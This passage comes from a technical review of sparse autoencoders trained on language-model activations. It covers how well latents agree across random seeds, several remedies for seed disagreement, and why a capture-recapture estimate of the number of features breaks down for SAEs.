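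- A soft-frozen decoder, whose directions can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- A frozen encoder, whose weights stay random, so that training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active at once, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 85% of the variance. The soft-frozen version explained 79%, the version with a frozen decoder 58% and the version with a frozen encoder 60%. The soft-frozen SAEs came close to the ordinary ones on the interpretability and editing tests described at the start.

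Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that SAEs may be in a lazy training regime, where small adjustments to the initial weights remove most of the loss. If this were true of most latents, SAEs trained from different seeds should agree poorly, because each starts from different directions.

With 73,728 random starting directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one closest to any given feature has a cosine of about 0.1 with it. A latent that must keep a cosine of 0.8 with that starting direction can reach a cosine of at most about 0.68 with the feature. If two such latents from different seeds were each as close to the same feature as this limit allows, their cosine with each other would be only about 0.68² ≈ 0.46.

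Song and colleagues measured a PW-MCC of 0.74 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on the same layer of the same model, with a dictionary of similar size. Assuming that the starting directions are spread evenly over the space, most of those latents must have moved well beyond the soft-frozen limit. Korznikov and colleagues also describe drawing the starting directions to follow the covariance of the activations, which would make them agree more closely across seeds before training.

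Many of the unstable latents have probably moved during training into a region that the seeds share, without settling on the same directions there. On GPT-2 they filled fewer dimensions than the stable latents, but if they had stayed near evenly spread starting points, they should have filled at least as many. The lazy regime might still describe some of them, since many activate too rarely to receive much training.

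Shared initial weights can also make SAEs agree for reasons unrelated to the model. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the team's public collection, started from the same seed. They think another group's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on this. For the same reason, PW-MCC is useful only if the runs start from independent weights.

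### Ways to make seeds agree

One remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the latents that recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and it scored slightly better on two standard tests and slightly worse on two others. The further training made some of the chosen latents less reproducible, so directions that don't recur evidently still help reduce the loss.

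Other remedies change the training of a single SAE:

- Ordered dictionaries, like Matryoshka SAEs, make growing groups of latents rebuild the activation on their own, which removes some of the freedom that different seeds resolve differently.
- Archetypal SAEs tie each direction to typical points in the data. The researchers behind *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* tried this on text and couldn't get competitive reconstruction.
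- Whitening the loss gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary little. On GPT-2 it reduced the unstable share but substantially worsened the reconstruction.

*Beyond SAEs* tested another remedy, ConSDL, in 36 combinations of model, dictionary size and sparsity. ConSDL's average similarity across seeds was 0.84 for dictionary directions and 0.78 for codes (when and how strongly latents activate). The reported improvements imply that the six SAE types averaged about 0.71 for directions and 0.57 for codes. Compared with the SAE type that scored best on each measure, ConSDL scored 2% higher for directions and 13% higher for codes.

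Higher agreement isn't always better. A version of ConSDL without the penalty on similar directions had slightly higher directional agreement on both models tested, but thousands of its latents were duplicates. Some methods train two SAEs together to make their latents match. PW-MCC between those two SAEs measures how well this training worked, so a fair test would need separately trained SAEs.

### From overlap to a count

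The overlap between seeds might seem to give an estimate of the number of features, G, that doesn't require a sweep over dictionary sizes. Biologists use a similar method to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If the second catch contains few marked fish, the lake must hold many more. With catches of n₁ and n₂ fish, of which m appear in both, the estimate is

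$$\hat{G} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

For the Llama 3 8B SAEs, both catches are 131,072 latents and m is 30% of that, so the estimate is 131,072 / 0.3, or about 437,000 features. This figure only illustrates the method and isn't a reliable estimate for Llama, because the method's assumptions fail for SAEs.

The method assumes that every feature is equally likely to be found in a run, which is not true of the nine seeds of Paulo and Belrose. Two of their Pythia-160M SAEs share 42% of 32,768 latents, which gives an estimate of 78,000 features in total. If every feature had a 42% chance of appearing in each run, about 1% of a run's latents (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight other runs. The measured share was 35%. That is about 11,500 latents per run, or 103,000 over all nine, which is more than the estimated total.

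The GPT-2 results contain a similar contradiction. An average reappearance rate of 75% at 16,384 latents implies about 22,000 features in layer 7, but the dictionary of 65,536 latents contained about 28,300 that recurred almost every time.

The method also assumes that the fish exist before anyone catches them. A latent may instead be a blend, a leftover from the random start or one of many equally good ways to divide a subspace, and then each run creates new ones. Three idealised cases with planted features show what happens to the formula:

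| Planted features, G | Dictionary size, J | What each run learns | Shared latents | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 80 | 80 features chosen at random | 8 | 800 |
| 800 | 80 | The 80 most common features | 80 | 80 |
| 80 | 160 | All 80 features and 80 random directions | 80 | 320 |

The formula is right only in the first case. When every seed learns the same common features, it returns the size of the dictionary, which is too low. When the dictionary is too large, it counts the surplus latents as evidence of unseen features, so the estimate is too high. SAEs on language models probably combine these two errors, so 437,000 could be too high or too low.

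The estimate also depends on how a shared latent is defined and how the autoencoders are trained. A lower cosine threshold, a smaller k or longer training would each raise the overlap and lower the estimate, even though the language model would be the same.

More runs would help correct for some latents being easier to catch than others. Statisticians have estimators for this problem that use the numbers of animals caught exactly once and exactly twice, and the 96 GPT-2 SAEs provide enough data to apply them. Among these studies, Paulo and Belrose come closest to such an analysis with the curve they fitted to their nine runs. If the curve's constant offset is real, every new run adds a roughly fixed number of latents that no other run has, and the total grows without limit. That total would measure how many different dictionaries SAE training can produce, which could be unlimited even for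 a network with a fixed number of features.
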